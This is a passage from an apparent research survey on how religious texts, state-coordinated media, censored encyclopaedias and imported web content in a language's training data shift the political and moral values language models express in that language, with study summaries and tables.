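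The amount of scripture is also tiny compared with the rest of a model's training data, even when developers repeat small corpora. A model may learn the grammar and vocabulary of a small language from the Bible but learn values from English text. Its answers in the small language would then sound biblical but express roughly the same values as its English ones. If scripture had more influence on the model's values, those answers would shift towards the views in scripture, most clearly on religious and moral questions.

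### Training on the Bible and the Quran

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested whether religious text changes a model's expressed values. They used mT5, a multilingual model that learns by filling gaps in text, and trained it a little further on text from one source at a time. They then checked which of its answers to value questions had changed.

The sources were the Bible, the Quran and Wikipedia, each in Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian. Within each source, the sentences in the four languages were translations of one another, so the researchers could vary language and content separately. They also trained the model on English news from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News. Most of the comparisons used 2,000 or 10,000 consecutive sentences.

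The questions were 237 of the fill-in-the-blank probes that Arora and colleagues developed. Each offered two words, such as "important" and "unimportant", and the one to which the model gave the higher probability counted as its answer. The questions were in 13 languages, including German, Urdu, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Only Persian and Korean were both training and test languages, so most of the results concern how text in one language affects answers in another.

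Training on 2,000 sentences of religious text changed between 9% and 43% of the answers, depending on the languages. The same amount of Wikipedia or news text changed between 7% and 35%. Religious text had a slightly larger effect, but the ranges largely overlap. Among the news sources, Reuters, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change the most answers.

In a given test language, the model changed its answers to mostly the same questions whether it had trained on Persian, Korean, Hindi or Russian. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of these four training languages. The questions affected in German differed from those affected in Vietnamese.

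These results suggest that many of the answers were unstable to begin with. Suppose the model gives "important" a probability of 51% and "unimportant" 49%. Almost any further training could change which answer is more likely, whatever the text was about. If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, a few thousand sentences would be much less likely to change it. Choenni and colleagues similarly suspect that the model's confidence in its answers varies by language.

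The Wikipedia text is a rough control because it takes few moral positions. At the ends of the two ranges, the share of answers that changed was only 2 and 8 percentage points higher with religious text than with the other sources. Training on the same religious sentences with their words in random order would be a better control. If this changed nearly as many answers, the meaning of the text could not have caused most of the changes.

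One result suggests that the religion of the text mattered. For each survey topic, the researchers counted how many answers stayed the same after training on each source. These counts differed most between sources on questions about religious values, and the researchers conclude that the Bible and the Quran probably affect these answers differently. Because the comparison covers only the number of changed answers, it does not show whether training on the Quran moved the model towards Islamic positions, or training on the Bible towards Christian ones.

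### Why the researchers doubt that content is the main cause

Choenni and colleagues also tried to identify the training sentences that caused each change. For each changed answer, they examined the 100 sentences ranked most influential by TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. If the meaning of a Bible verse had changed an answer, the Korean and Russian versions of that verse should both appear among those 100.

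When training in two languages produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the most influential sentences were translations of each other. This overlap may be no more than chance would produce. Two random selections of 100 sentences would share five on average, or 5%, if both were drawn from the same 2,000 sentences, and one if drawn from the same 10,000.

Within a single training language, by contrast, the same sentences often influenced answers in several test languages. The overlap reached 20% for Persian and Hindi, 49% for Korean and 62% for Russian. Some sentences therefore seem to have had a strong effect because of their wording in that language, perhaps rare words or unusual grammar, rather than their meaning. The researchers conclude that the content of the text might not be the main reason for the changes.

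Their own results give some reason for caution about this conclusion. In another experiment, they trained the model on all four languages at once. Russian and Persian sentences had the most influence on average with the Bible, and Russian and Korean sentences had the most with the Quran. The Bible result held when they repeated the training with a different random starting point. If only the form of the language mattered, the order should have been similar for both books, although the two books also differ in style. Tracing a model's output to individual training sentences is also still difficult, and earlier methods were unreliable for tracing facts.

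Training on the religious text did not consistently bring the model's answers closer to those of the test language's speakers. The researchers compared the model's answers with surveys from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam before and after training. The table shows the change in rank correlation for each country's own language, averaged over the four training languages.

| | After the Bible | After the Quran |
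|---|---|---|
| German, compared with Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Serbian, compared with Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Urdu, compared with Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Vietnamese, compared with Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Training on religious text brought the model's answers closer to survey data from the matching country only in German, where the Quran helped more than the Bible. Training on the Quran made the model's Urdu answers less like those of Pakistanis, nearly all of whom are Muslim. Choenni and colleagues report that training mostly improved the match with survey data, but they compared every test language with all four countries, including pairs such as Tagalog and Germany. Even then, the correlation rose in only 55 of 104 cases, and it stayed low throughout, so the model matched none of the populations well.

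The model's answers in the 13 test languages became very similar to one another after it was trained on the text in only one language. They remained more distinct when it was trained on the same text in all four languages, and the pattern of similarities between languages then came closest to the pattern in the surveys. So training on identical content in several languages does not necessarily produce identical answers, at least when the model already knows the languages well.

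The experiment provides little evidence about the smallest languages because all 13 test languages have at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles. The model had learned each of them from varied text before it was trained on the religious sentences. In a small language, scripture might be almost all of the training text. The amount of religious text was also modest. The Bible has about 31,000 verses, so a sample of 2,000 consecutive sentences could come entirely from a historical narrative or a list of laws. Raising the number to 10,000 usually changed more answers, and the researchers consider the amount of text more important than its language or source.

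### What speech models show

*Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2023) describes models from Meta that turn speech into text in 1,107 languages. Meta trained them mainly on recordings of people reading the New Testament aloud, matched with the written text. Because this could make the models' output religious, the researchers tested for that effect in 51 languages.

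The researchers compared these models with others trained on recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles. Both sets of models transcribed the same Wikipedia readings. To find words typical of religious text without needing speakers of every language, they listed words at least twice as frequent in the New Testament material as in a general web crawl. They then measured how often each model produced these words.

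The models trained on scripture produced the listed words only 0.7 percentage points more often on average. Even this small difference may overstate the religious bias, since the lists contained many ordinary words. The English list included "you", "that" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker found that most words on the Mongolian list had no particular religious meaning. Only two of the Persian words were religious, those for "Jesus" and "spirit". The model trained on scripture wrote them four times in the whole test, and the other model never did. The scripture-trained model also wrote the word for "hand" 15 times more often.

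Pratap and colleagues conclude that their models have only a slight bias and acknowledge that their word lists were imprecise. Because so many of the listed words are ordinary, the average could also hide a larger increase in a few religious ones. The Persian result shows this can happen, although it involved only four instances.

Transcription is a weak test of values because the recording largely determines the output. If a speaker says that divorce is sometimes justified, a good model transcribes those words, whatever views on divorce its training text contains. Bias can appear only when the sound is unclear and similar words are plausible. A request for marriage advice leaves the answer open, so the opinions in the training text can affect the reply much more. The speech experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a language from scripture without inserting much religious vocabulary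 into transcripts, but it does not show how the model would respond when asked for an opinion.

### Translations and completions

A model has more choice of words when it translates than when it transcribes, because a sentence can have several correct translations. Domingues et al. (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, found traces of the Bible in the English output of a model that translated from Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of South America. They took a German-to-English translation model and trained it further on Bible text, dictionary examples or both.

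A model trained only on the Bible could not translate everyday sentences. Adding the Bible to the dictionary examples made the translator substantially more accurate than using the dictionary alone. But the best translator also inserted a measurable amount of biblical text into its output, and the researchers were concerned about releasing it to an Indigenous community. Leaving the Bible out would have prevented these insertions but made the translations less accurate.

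Evaluations that use religious text can miss this problem. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025), a study of translation for Guinea-Bissau Creole, notes that several earlier projects trained and tested their models on the Bible. Such a test gives higher scores to models that sound like scripture and doesn't measure how they handle a conversation at a market or a clinic.

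Models that complete sentences have even more freedom in their choice of words. Lignos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a Twi model on JW300 and had it fill in missing words. The model often chose biblical names. Its completions were grammatically correct, but they suggest that it had not learned to write about much beyond its religious training text. There are only a few examples, however, and a biblical name does not express a moral position. Names such as Mary and Joseph may also be common among Twi speakers, many of whom are Christian.

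Together, these experiments suggest that religious text shows up more in the output when a task leaves the model more choice. But they used different models, languages and measures, so the apparent trend may have other causes. None tested a model's answers to moral or political questions in a language it had learned mainly from scripture.

### Measuring values where scripture dominates

Researchers have continued to measure religious bias in 2025 and 2026, but they tested existing models and did not vary the training text. *Bias Beyond English* (2025) compared several models and found consistently higher religious bias scores in Thai and Indonesian than in the other languages tested. It suggests that cultural influences could be responsible, and it attributes the generally high bias scores in Thai to a shortage of training text. However, Thai is among the 20 largest languages in FineWeb2,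 with almost 36 million documents. Neither Thai nor Indonesian gets most of its text from Bible sites, so a high religious bias score alone does not show that a model learned a language from scripture.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) uses a measure that would suit this problem better than a count of religious words. The researchers told commercial models that they were considering converting from one religion to another, then swapped the two religions and compared how positive the replies were. The models consistently treated some religions differently from others. The researchers do not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and in what they require of members. The comparison also does not link the differences to a language or to particular training text. Researchers could test for such a link by asking the same questions in English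 and in a small language with mostly Christian text, then checking whether the replies in the small language are more favourable to Christianity.

For most of the smallest languages, researchers can't test how closely a model's answers match those of the language's speakers, because the World Values Survey has no questionnaire in these languages and rarely reports their speakers' answers separately. Researchers would first need to survey the speakers. They would also need speakers to translate the questions, because a machine translation system trained on scripture might make the questions sound religious.

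Researchers could avoid some of these problems by treating a large language as if it were small. Indonesian would be a good choice because it has about 100 million documents in FineWeb2 and published survey results, and most of its speakers are Muslim. A team could train several otherwise identical models on the usual mixture of other languages but limit each to about a million words of Indonesian. One model would get only the Bible, another only *Watchtower* articles or similar religious magazines, a third only a translation of the Quran with commentaries, and a fourth a sample of ordinary Indonesian web pages.

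If the models gave similar answers to value questions in Indonesian, their opinions would probably come from the other languages. If the answers differed, the team could check whether each model had moved towards the positions in its own text and whether any had moved closer to the survey results. Like the Polish experiment proposed earlier, this one would need repeated training runs and a comprehension test. The test should use everyday Indonesian, because the model whose only Indonesian text was the Bible might never have learned the words for "election" or "vaccine".

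## News and state media

Religious writing dominates the web text of many of the smallest languages. In languages with somewhat more text, news sites can supply a noticeable share, and governments own, fund or direct many of those sites. A government that controls the press can therefore change the kind of text a model learns from in the country's language without dealing with an AI company.

### State media in the web crawl

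In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much of two public training corpora, FineWeb2 and its English companion FineWeb, comes from state media. They defined state media as news outlets that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, an annually updated database, had a language model suggest the outlets' web addresses, and checked the suggestions by hand. They then extracted every page from these addresses in both corpora. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, came out in October 2026 and contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

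State Media Monitor grades each outlet on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues combined its seven grades into two groups, controlled and independent. Controlled outlets, such as China's Xinhua news agency, report what the government wants. Independent outlets, such as the BBC, may depend on public money but make their own editorial decisions. The table gives figures for ten of the languages in FineWeb2. The last two columns do not always add up to 100% because some outlets have no grade.

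| | Pages in the language | From state media | Controlled, as a share of state media pages | Independent, as a share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% |
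| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% | 9.0% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% | 1.6% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% |

Belarusian and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, get almost the same share of their text from state media. That text comes entirely from independent broadcasters in Nynorsk but mostly from controlled outlets in Belarusian, so we expect it to affect a model's answers about the government differently in the two languages. State media supply only 1% of the Russian pages, but this is about 7 million pages, nearly three times as many as the corpus has in Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian together.

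State media pages in a language sometimes come from a foreign government. Nearly all the state media text in Hausa, a language of Nigeria and Niger, comes from independent outlets, probably including foreign broadcasters with Hausa services, such as the BBC. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia to the controlled group. Radio Free Asia has published in Uyghur, so some of the Uyghur pages in that group could be American and critical of China.

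Publishers also affect the balance when they block crawlers. In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mostly in two jumps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From late 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while controlled outlets lost far fewer pages. Li and colleagues attribute the fall in independent pages to publishers opting out of web crawls.

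Controlled outlets still made up very little of the English web in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the shares above shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 grades to every year. With the 2022 grades, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%. The non-English corpus ends in mid-2024, so it cannot show whether the later wave of blocking had the same effect in other languages.

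Blocking also matters because many chat models search the web before they answer. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, argues that these models often send users to state media because it is free, while prominent Western outlets have paywalls and block AI crawlers. Li and colleagues tested the effect of such searches with questions about 251 disputed territories. When models could look up articles from a country's state media, their answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. This effect comes from text the model reads while answering, so researchers have to switch off web search to measure the effect of training text.

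### Counting text instead of websites

WorldStateMedia covers only the outlets' own websites, although other sites copy their articles. In a paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues instead looked for the text of state-coordinated media, which is news that a government scripts or curates, whoever publishes it. For China, they had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

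In the first of six studies, the researchers compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. They measured the overlap in five-word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted any score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two documents of equal length, with no repeated sequences, score 0.2 if they share a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants read pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought that 86% of the pairs involved copying, either from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other thought that 95% did.

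More than 3.1 million documents in the Chinese corpus, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. State-coordinated text is therefore a small part of the Chinese corpus but a much larger part of the Chinese text from which a model can learn about the Communist Party.

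Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so an audit by web address would have found only those, or about 0.2% of the corpus (12% of the 1.64% that matched). Most of the matching documents shared some passages with an official article rather than reprinting it. The researchers think this overlap comes mainly from the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet.

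*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same team in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in such a corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. The team identified state-produced news by matching text but Wikipedia by web address, so the figure includes copies of official articles but not copies of Wikipedia articles. When the team matched Wikipedia by text too, the ratio was about 12.

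Public corpora do not show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised the official text. The researchers picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether its continuation was nearly identical to the real one. The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases, at least as high a rate as for the other phrases.

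In the published examples, the memorised official phrases include stock formulas about Xi Jinping's thought, which also appear in speeches, notices and school essays. Many of the ordinary web phrases are disclaimers, such as a notice that a site does not endorse the articles it reposts. A model's ability to complete a formula shows that its training text contained the government's wording many times, but not that it contained the newspaper articles. Three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripted articles are less likely to appear elsewhere, and the researchers report that the finding held for these too.

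### Changing only the kind of text

Finding state-coordinated text in the training data does not show that it changes a model's answers. There was already evidence of such an effect in English from Feng and colleagues (2023), who studied models trained on partisan text in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. According to Li and colleagues' summary, pretrained models reflected the political biases of their training text and carried them over into detecting hate speech and misinformation.

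In their third study, Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 further training on Chinese text. They used the version with 13 billion parameters, which had read little Chinese and probably almost no Chinese state-coordinated media. They trained it separately on three corpora of up to 64,000 documents:

| | Who controls the text | What the researchers matched to the scripted articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | The government wrote the script | |
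| Other news | The state controls the newspapers but did not script the article | Topic, year and length |
| Web text | Various authors, excluding documents that match state-coordinated media | Length |

They then fine-tuned every version on the same English examples so that it could answer questions, and asked each one 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of the original Llama 2, which had received only the English fine-tuning, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. When the questions were in Chinese, it chose the answer from the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

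Training on unscripted news or web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than training on scripted news. For example, when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web text both said it is. The two versions trained on news denied it, with the unscripted-news version describing a hybrid system and the scripted-news version calling China a democracy.

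The comparison between the two kinds of news is the paper's best evidence that the kind of text in a language affects the values a model expresses in it. Both corpora are in Chinese, contain the same number of articles and cover similar topics in the same years, so neither the amount of Chinese text nor the choice of events can easily explain the difference. It must come from how the scripted articles present those events, or from chance. The published error margins (about 6 or 7 percentage points either way at 80%) reflect variation between questions but not between training runs.

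The effect of the web text is harder to interpret. More Chinese text of any kind may weaken the influence of English on a model's Chinese answers. Chinese speakers may also write more warmly about China than English speakers do, whatever the government wants. But the web text also carried some state influence, since it had been subject to censorship and the matching would have missed paraphrases of official articles. Training another version on web pages from Taiwan, converted to the characters used on the mainland, would help separate these explanations. If that version also favoured the Chinese government more than the original model did, state control of the text would not be needed to explain the shift.

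Training on scripted news also made answers more favourable in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, less strongly, Korean. Of the languages tested, these three share the most tokens with simplified Chinese, with traditional Chinese sharing the most and Korean the least of the three. Traditional Chinese is the same language in an older form of the script, and Japanese uses many Chinese characters. English answers changed too, but less than Chinese ones. News that a government writes for its own citizens can therefore influence answers in a neighbouring country's language, apparently in part because the two languages write some words alike.

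The size of the effect probably depends on when in training the text appears. Llama 2 was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, of which 0.13%, or 2.6 billion, were Chinese. If a scripted article averages 1,000 tokens, 6,400 of them contain 6.4 million tokens, equal to only about 0.25% of the Chinese text already in its training data. Such a small addition would probably have less influence if it were spread throughout pretraining. Waight and colleagues point out that text seen late in training affects models more strongly. They regard the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim that it reproduces commercial training.

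However, the effect survived the later English fine-tuning. That fine-tuning taught the model to follow instructions and did not cover Chinese politics, so a developer who targeted the topic might have removed the effect more successfully.

### Commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with questions such as whether a given leader is a good leader or a dictator, and whether a country's courts can serve its people's interests. On questions about China, the nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable than its English one 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

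In a larger test, language models judged answers to 828 questions about six countries. The table shows how often the answer in Chinese won on questions about China.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 72.6% | GPT-4o: 84.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet: 68.8% | Claude 3 Opus: 88.2% |

The gap between the languages was wider in each company's larger, more capable model. The models' Chinese answers were more favourable to Russia and North Korea in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, but there was no clear pattern for the United States and the United Kingdom, so they were not kinder to governments in general. Favourable coverage of friendly governments in the Chinese press would explain this, while patriotism among Chinese writers would not. Another possible explanation is that the Chinese public thinks better of Russia than English speakers do.

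The fifth study used questions from real people. The researchers took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 similar questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

Such questions are rare. In a sample of WildChat, the team estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. About 30% of those prompts asked for information or an opinion (roughly 0.5% of all Chinese conversations), and nearly half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. Any slant in that writing can reach readers who never used the model.

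### Thirty-seven countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues asked the same kinds of questions about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. One government's media policy therefore probably affects most of the text in each language. This criterion excludes English, Spanish and Arabic but keeps Turkmen, Vietnamese, Polish and Finnish. They also left out languages that GPT-4o could not translate reliably. They asked each model about 134 questions per country, once in English and once in the country's language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index, on which a higher score means a freer press.

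The less free a country's press, the more often the models gave the more favourable answer in that country's language. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the local language. The researchers suggest that competing news organisations have a commercial reason to publish negative stories, which would also end up in the training text.

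The team also asked questions about the United States and China in the same languages, to check whether models answer more favorably about any government in some languages. The pattern did not appear in those answers. For the 37 countries, it still appeared when the team used Spanish instead of English as the comparison language. With Chinese as the comparison language, it appeared in three of the four models.

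From these results, Waight and colleagues hypothesize that an institution influences a model most when it produces a large volume of a particular kind of text and phrases its key ideas consistently, which makes them easier for a model to learn. The language must also be scarce in the training data and be used mostly in one country, so that little text from elsewhere competes. The institution does not have to be a government. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules from more than 59 countries, the team found signs that public health agencies influence models too, and that this influence depends on how much the language's use is confined to one country.

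WorldStateMedia suggests where to look for such influence. Turkmen seems to meet the conditions well because it has few web pages, most of its speakers live in Turkmenistan, and controlled outlets supply at least 5% of its text. Arabic gets nearly as large a share from controlled outlets, but these belong to many governments, which often disagree. Uyghur, Belarusian and Khmer have some of the highest shares of state media, but none is among the 37.

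### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues say that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but that state media control best explains all of them. The weakest step in the argument is from the experiment with Llama 2 to the commercial models. The developers of GPT and Claude might have filtered out much of the Chinese news, or they might have used Chinese preference judgments from people with a favourable view of the government. Outsiders can see that the Chinese answers are more favourable, but not whether either of these happened. To isolate the effect of state media, researchers would need a commercial model trained without it, and none is available.

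Using models as judges is less of a problem for Chinese than for the other languages. GPT-4o judged the GPT models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Claude models, so a judge could share the bias of the model it was judging. The researchers collected human judgments for a sample of the Chinese and English pairs and used them to correct the estimates, which changed little. This correction did not cover the study of 37 languages. The team repeated that study with other judges and display formats, but all models may misread criticism in Tajik or Turkmen more often than in Italian.

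A model that is poor at Turkmen might also give vague answers, which can look more favourable than precise, critical answers in English. This would explain part of the pattern if languages with little text mostly belonged to countries without a free press. Estonian is a counterexample, because it has much less text than English and Estonia has one of the freest presses in the world. But Estonian still has over 40 times as many pages in FineWeb2 as Turkmen.

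The last study is a correlation between countries, so it also has the confounders of Kazemi's regression, such as wealth. Press freedom is also an indirect measure of what the training text contains. People in a country without a free press may praise the government because they read state media, fear criticising the government, or approve of it. The text affects the model in each case, but only the first would be an effect of state-coordinated media. A more direct test would use the share of each language's pages that comes from controlled outlets. The case for state media would be stronger if that share predicted favourable answers among countries with similar press freedom. This test would still miss copies of state media text on other websites, which were most of the matches in Chinese.

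Attitudes to a government are only one part of the values a model expresses. None of the six studies covered divorce, religion or raising children. State-coordinated text is concentrated in documents about leaders and institutions, so it is less likely to influence answers about family life. A model could call China a democracy only in Chinese but give the same marriage advice in both languages.

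### Newer models

The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced, so the team repeated the studies on newer ones and published the results on a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page, which compares answers in Chinese and English, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers this time, which makes it less likely that one judge's bias explains the result.

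DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a small gap between languages, with a score of 59% for its Chinese answers about China. The gap was small because its English answers were already very favourable. For example, in English it described China's legal system as fundamentally fair. Comparing languages therefore understates a model's bias when the bias is the same in both.

The new figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. In the paper, a refusal counted as an answer and usually lost to a substantive one. On the website, the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the study of many countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, according to the web page *Cross-National Audit*. If a model mostly refuses the questions on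 which its answers would differ most between languages, dropping them makes it look more consistent than it is.

Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in current models across 38 countries, apparently the original 37 and China. The correlation is very strong, but each country's score is an average over many questions, which removes much of the noise, so press freedom would predict any single answer far less well.

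Messing also writes that newer models memorise state media text at much higher rates. Part of this rise may come from the method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, another page of the website, the researchers told only the new models to continue the text directly, without comment. The new models could also write up to four times as many tokens, and the researchers looked for a match anywhere in the output, so longer answers had more chances to match. Comparing official and ordinary phrases within one model avoids this problem, and the new models still completed the official phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

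### Filtering as a choice of values

To limit the influence of state media, developers can remove some of it before training, as Bergmanis and colleagues did when they discarded about 5% of TildeOpen's Russian documents. State media websites make up only 1% of the Russian pages in FineWeb2. If TildeOpen's Russian text was similar, most of the discarded documents must have come from other websites.

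The Chinese results show why filtering is difficult. A filter that blocks the addresses of government and news sites would miss 88% of the documents that match state-coordinated media. A filter that searches for official phrases would catch more of them, but it would also remove text by critics who quote those phrases. This second filter would delete up to 24% of the documents that mention a particular leader or institution, so the model would have less Chinese text about Chinese politics to learn from. Neither filter would restore criticism that censors had deleted from news sites or encyclopaedias.

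One objection to filtering is that the developer has to decide what counts as propaganda, which is itself a choice of values. A Latvian company and a Russian one would probably draw the line in different places. Even a neutral-looking rule, such as removing every outlet that State Media Monitor lists as controlled, depends on someone's judgment. That rule would have kept Voice of America under the 2024 grades and removed it under the 2025 ones, including articles from years when it was graded independent.

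Leaving the crawl unfiltered is also a choice, because it overrepresents governments that publish a lot for free and underrepresents newspapers that block crawlers. Li and colleagues compared Russian and Ukrainian state media using about 216,000 English articles from Russian outlets and about 4,000 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles say that Crimea rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian articles say that Russia annexed it. A developer who trains on all of them includes about 50 times as many articles from the Russian side.

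A developer can publish its filtering rule and test the rule's effect. Tilde's evaluation did not test whether the filtering changed TildeOpen's political answers in Russian. The company could test this by training two smaller versions of the model, one with the removed documents added back and one with the same number of randomly chosen Russian documents instead. It could then ask both about the Russian government, the war in Ukraine and topics unrelated to politics.

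## Encyclopaedias, translated pages and imported content

Much web text has looser ties to the people who speak its language than state news agency reports do, since those are mostly written in a country's own language by journalists working there. An Arabic encyclopaedia article may describe a town in Ohio, and a Tamil page may be a machine translation of an English article on how to be happy. Both add to their language's share of the training data but contain little about what its speakers believe. If a developer doubles a language's share with such text, the model may become more fluent in the language while its answers stay as close to foreign opinion as before.

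### Two Chinese encyclopaedias

The source of a text can matter even when language, genre and training method stay the same. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, the encyclopaedia that mainland readers are more likely to use. China has blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia since May 2015. Baidu Baike reviews every edit before publishing it and requires editors to register under their real names. Entries on national leaders, the military and other sensitive topics may cite only government outlets. When the researchers tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

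They compared the two encyclopaedias using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 here), much as the models in Mukherjee's study did. An algorithm reads a large amount of text and adjusts the numbers until the lists for words that often occur together point in similar directions. Other researchers had already trained embeddings on each encyclopaedia with the same algorithm, so any difference between the two sets had to come from the text.

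Yang and Roberts scored each political word by how much closer it lies to positive words than to negative ones:

score = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

The cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "democracy" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative ones in one encyclopaedia. Its score is the difference, 0.10. If the averages in the other encyclopaedia are 0.22 and 0.27, the score is −0.05, which means the word has more negative associations there than in the first.

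The researchers used two lists of positive and negative words. One was drawn from the themes of Chinese propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity as positive and words for chaos and decline as negative. The other was a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows the difference between the encyclopaedias in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. A negative number means Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia.

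| | Propaganda themes | General praise and criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Most of the differences are what one would expect from censorship. The results for freedom and collective action depend on the word list, so Baidu Baike seems to link them with disorder without criticising them in general. Baidu Baike appears more favourable to dissidents on the general word list, probably because it has so little text about them. Two thirds of the 18 dissidents studied have more pages linking to them in Chinese Wikipedia than in Baidu Baike, although Baidu Baike has 16 times as many entries.

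These associations carried over when Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with either encyclopaedia (82.8% and 81.6% for the best type of program), but the errors differed. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types of program judged headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively. One of them gave a negative label to a headline in which Taiwan's president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy too. Judgments of headlines about the Communist Party or surveillance did not clearly differ.

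The design separates the source of the text from its language, but not from the amount of text, because Baidu Baike is much larger. Yang and Roberts also acknowledge that they cannot isolate censorship from other differences, such as who chooses to edit each site. Neither encyclopaedia is a good record of mainland opinion, because officials limit what Baidu Baike's editors can write and most people in mainland China cannot easily reach Wikipedia. Adding either one to a model's training data would raise the share of Chinese text, but the two would push the model's associations with democracy in opposite directions.

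### Western names in Arabic text

Arabic has far more web text than most languages, and developers have built several models for it alone. If text in a language reliably reflected local culture, these models should reflect Arab culture. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Having Beer after Prayer?* with 20,368 names of people, dishes, drinks, clothes, cities, authors, places of worship and sports clubs, each associated with either the Arab world or the West. They removed the name from each of 628 sentences taken from Arabic Twitter posts. In 250 of these, the rest of the sentence made clear that only an Arab name would fit, for example because the writer mentions cooking an Arab dish.

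For each sentence, the researchers paired Western names with Arab ones and counted how often a model gave the Western name the higher probability:

score = pairs in which the Western name is more probable / all pairs

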